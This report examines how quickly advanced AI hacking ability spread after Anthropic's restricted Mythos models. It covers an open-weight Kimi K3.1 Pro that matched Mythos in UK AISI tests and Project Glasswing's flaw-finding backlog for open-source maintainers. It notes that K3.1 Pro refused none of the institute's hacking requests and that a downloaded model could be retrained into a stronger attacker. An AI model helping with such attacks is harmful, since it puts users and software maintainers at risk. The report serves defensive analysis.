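Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. It was the first model of that class that ordinary customers could use (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). The US export order soon took it offline, but Anthropic restored access worldwide by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 did not end the buffer, because its safeguards blocked much of the help a hacker would want.

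The buffer ended, at least for some kinds of attack, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the institute's hardest one. No earlier open-weight model had reached this level. Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model launched alongside Fable 5, is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so K3.1 Pro has probably caught up with both at this kind of task. K3.1 Pro refused none of the institute's requests, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026).

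Defenders had 211 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of the first comparable model that anyone could download. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, and Moonshot published one five months later.

The buffer may have lasted longer for writing exploits, programs that turn a known flaw into a working attack, because Moonshot had filtered K3.1 Pro's training data. K3.1 Pro may therefore still trail the American model Mythos Preview at exploit writing, which was Mythos Preview's clearest advance.

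The buffer could have been shorter for a few well-equipped groups. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. In July, Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but anyone who downloaded it could in principle have given it similar training, with Moonshot's skill and a great deal of compute. This is close to the danger Toner described, in which a model people already have suddenly becomes a much better hacker.

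### How large the jump was

Critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 tests and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about two or three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models equal because they relied on results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or from tests so easy that both models scored close to full marks.

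Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was less sure how much better Mythos Preview was at finding them. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the extra spending may explain some of the increase. In curl, a heavily tested program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

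A jump ahead of the trend also gives people less warning. Anyone who extrapolated the trend in early 2026 would have expected frontier models to reach Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws in about November, the month Moonshot published K3.1 Pro. A defender who relied on that forecast would have had almost no time to prepare.

### What defenders repaired

Companies that owned their code made quick progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Some of the work did not need the restricted model. Business customers used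 the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was much harder to repair. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by the time of the update and told their maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws. The maintainers had patched 75 of them. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, report it privately, write a patch and get users to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

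The queue then grew. The figures below come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), in which Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared two versions of Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings.

| Open-source findings | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
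| Duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Garrity calls this a "staggering failure". The recorded number of repairs is almost certainly too low. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and a duplicate report may mean that someone else has already dealt with the flaw. Many findings are minor or mistaken. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports and judged another six low severity. But even if the true number of repairs were ten times the recorded number, less than 6% of the findings would have been fixed.

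The record doesn't include what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own products. Anthropic and its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws across the whole project by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure counts flaws found, whether or not they were fixed, so we can't tell from it how much safer the partners' software became.

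VulnCheck also identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had discovered, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But he published the count five days after the weights of K3.1 Pro became available, so it mostly covers a period when few attackers could have had a comparable model. Counts from the next few months will be a better test of his claim.

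Glasswing supports part of each side's case. The restriction lasted only months, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect, but it let Mozilla and other large organisations search their software first. It also kept the model from most defenders. About 200 organisations had joined the programme by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced tools. The schools, small utilities and local agencies that most need help would have needed security staff to use the model well. Many of them use software written by others and will depend on volunteers to repair it.

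More access would have produced more findings, but there were too few people to check them and write fixes. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In October it launched a scanning service for open-source projects that, according to VulnCheck, leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. Paying maintainers, or giving them a reliable fix with each report, would probably have been a better use of the seven months than finding another 10,000 flaws.
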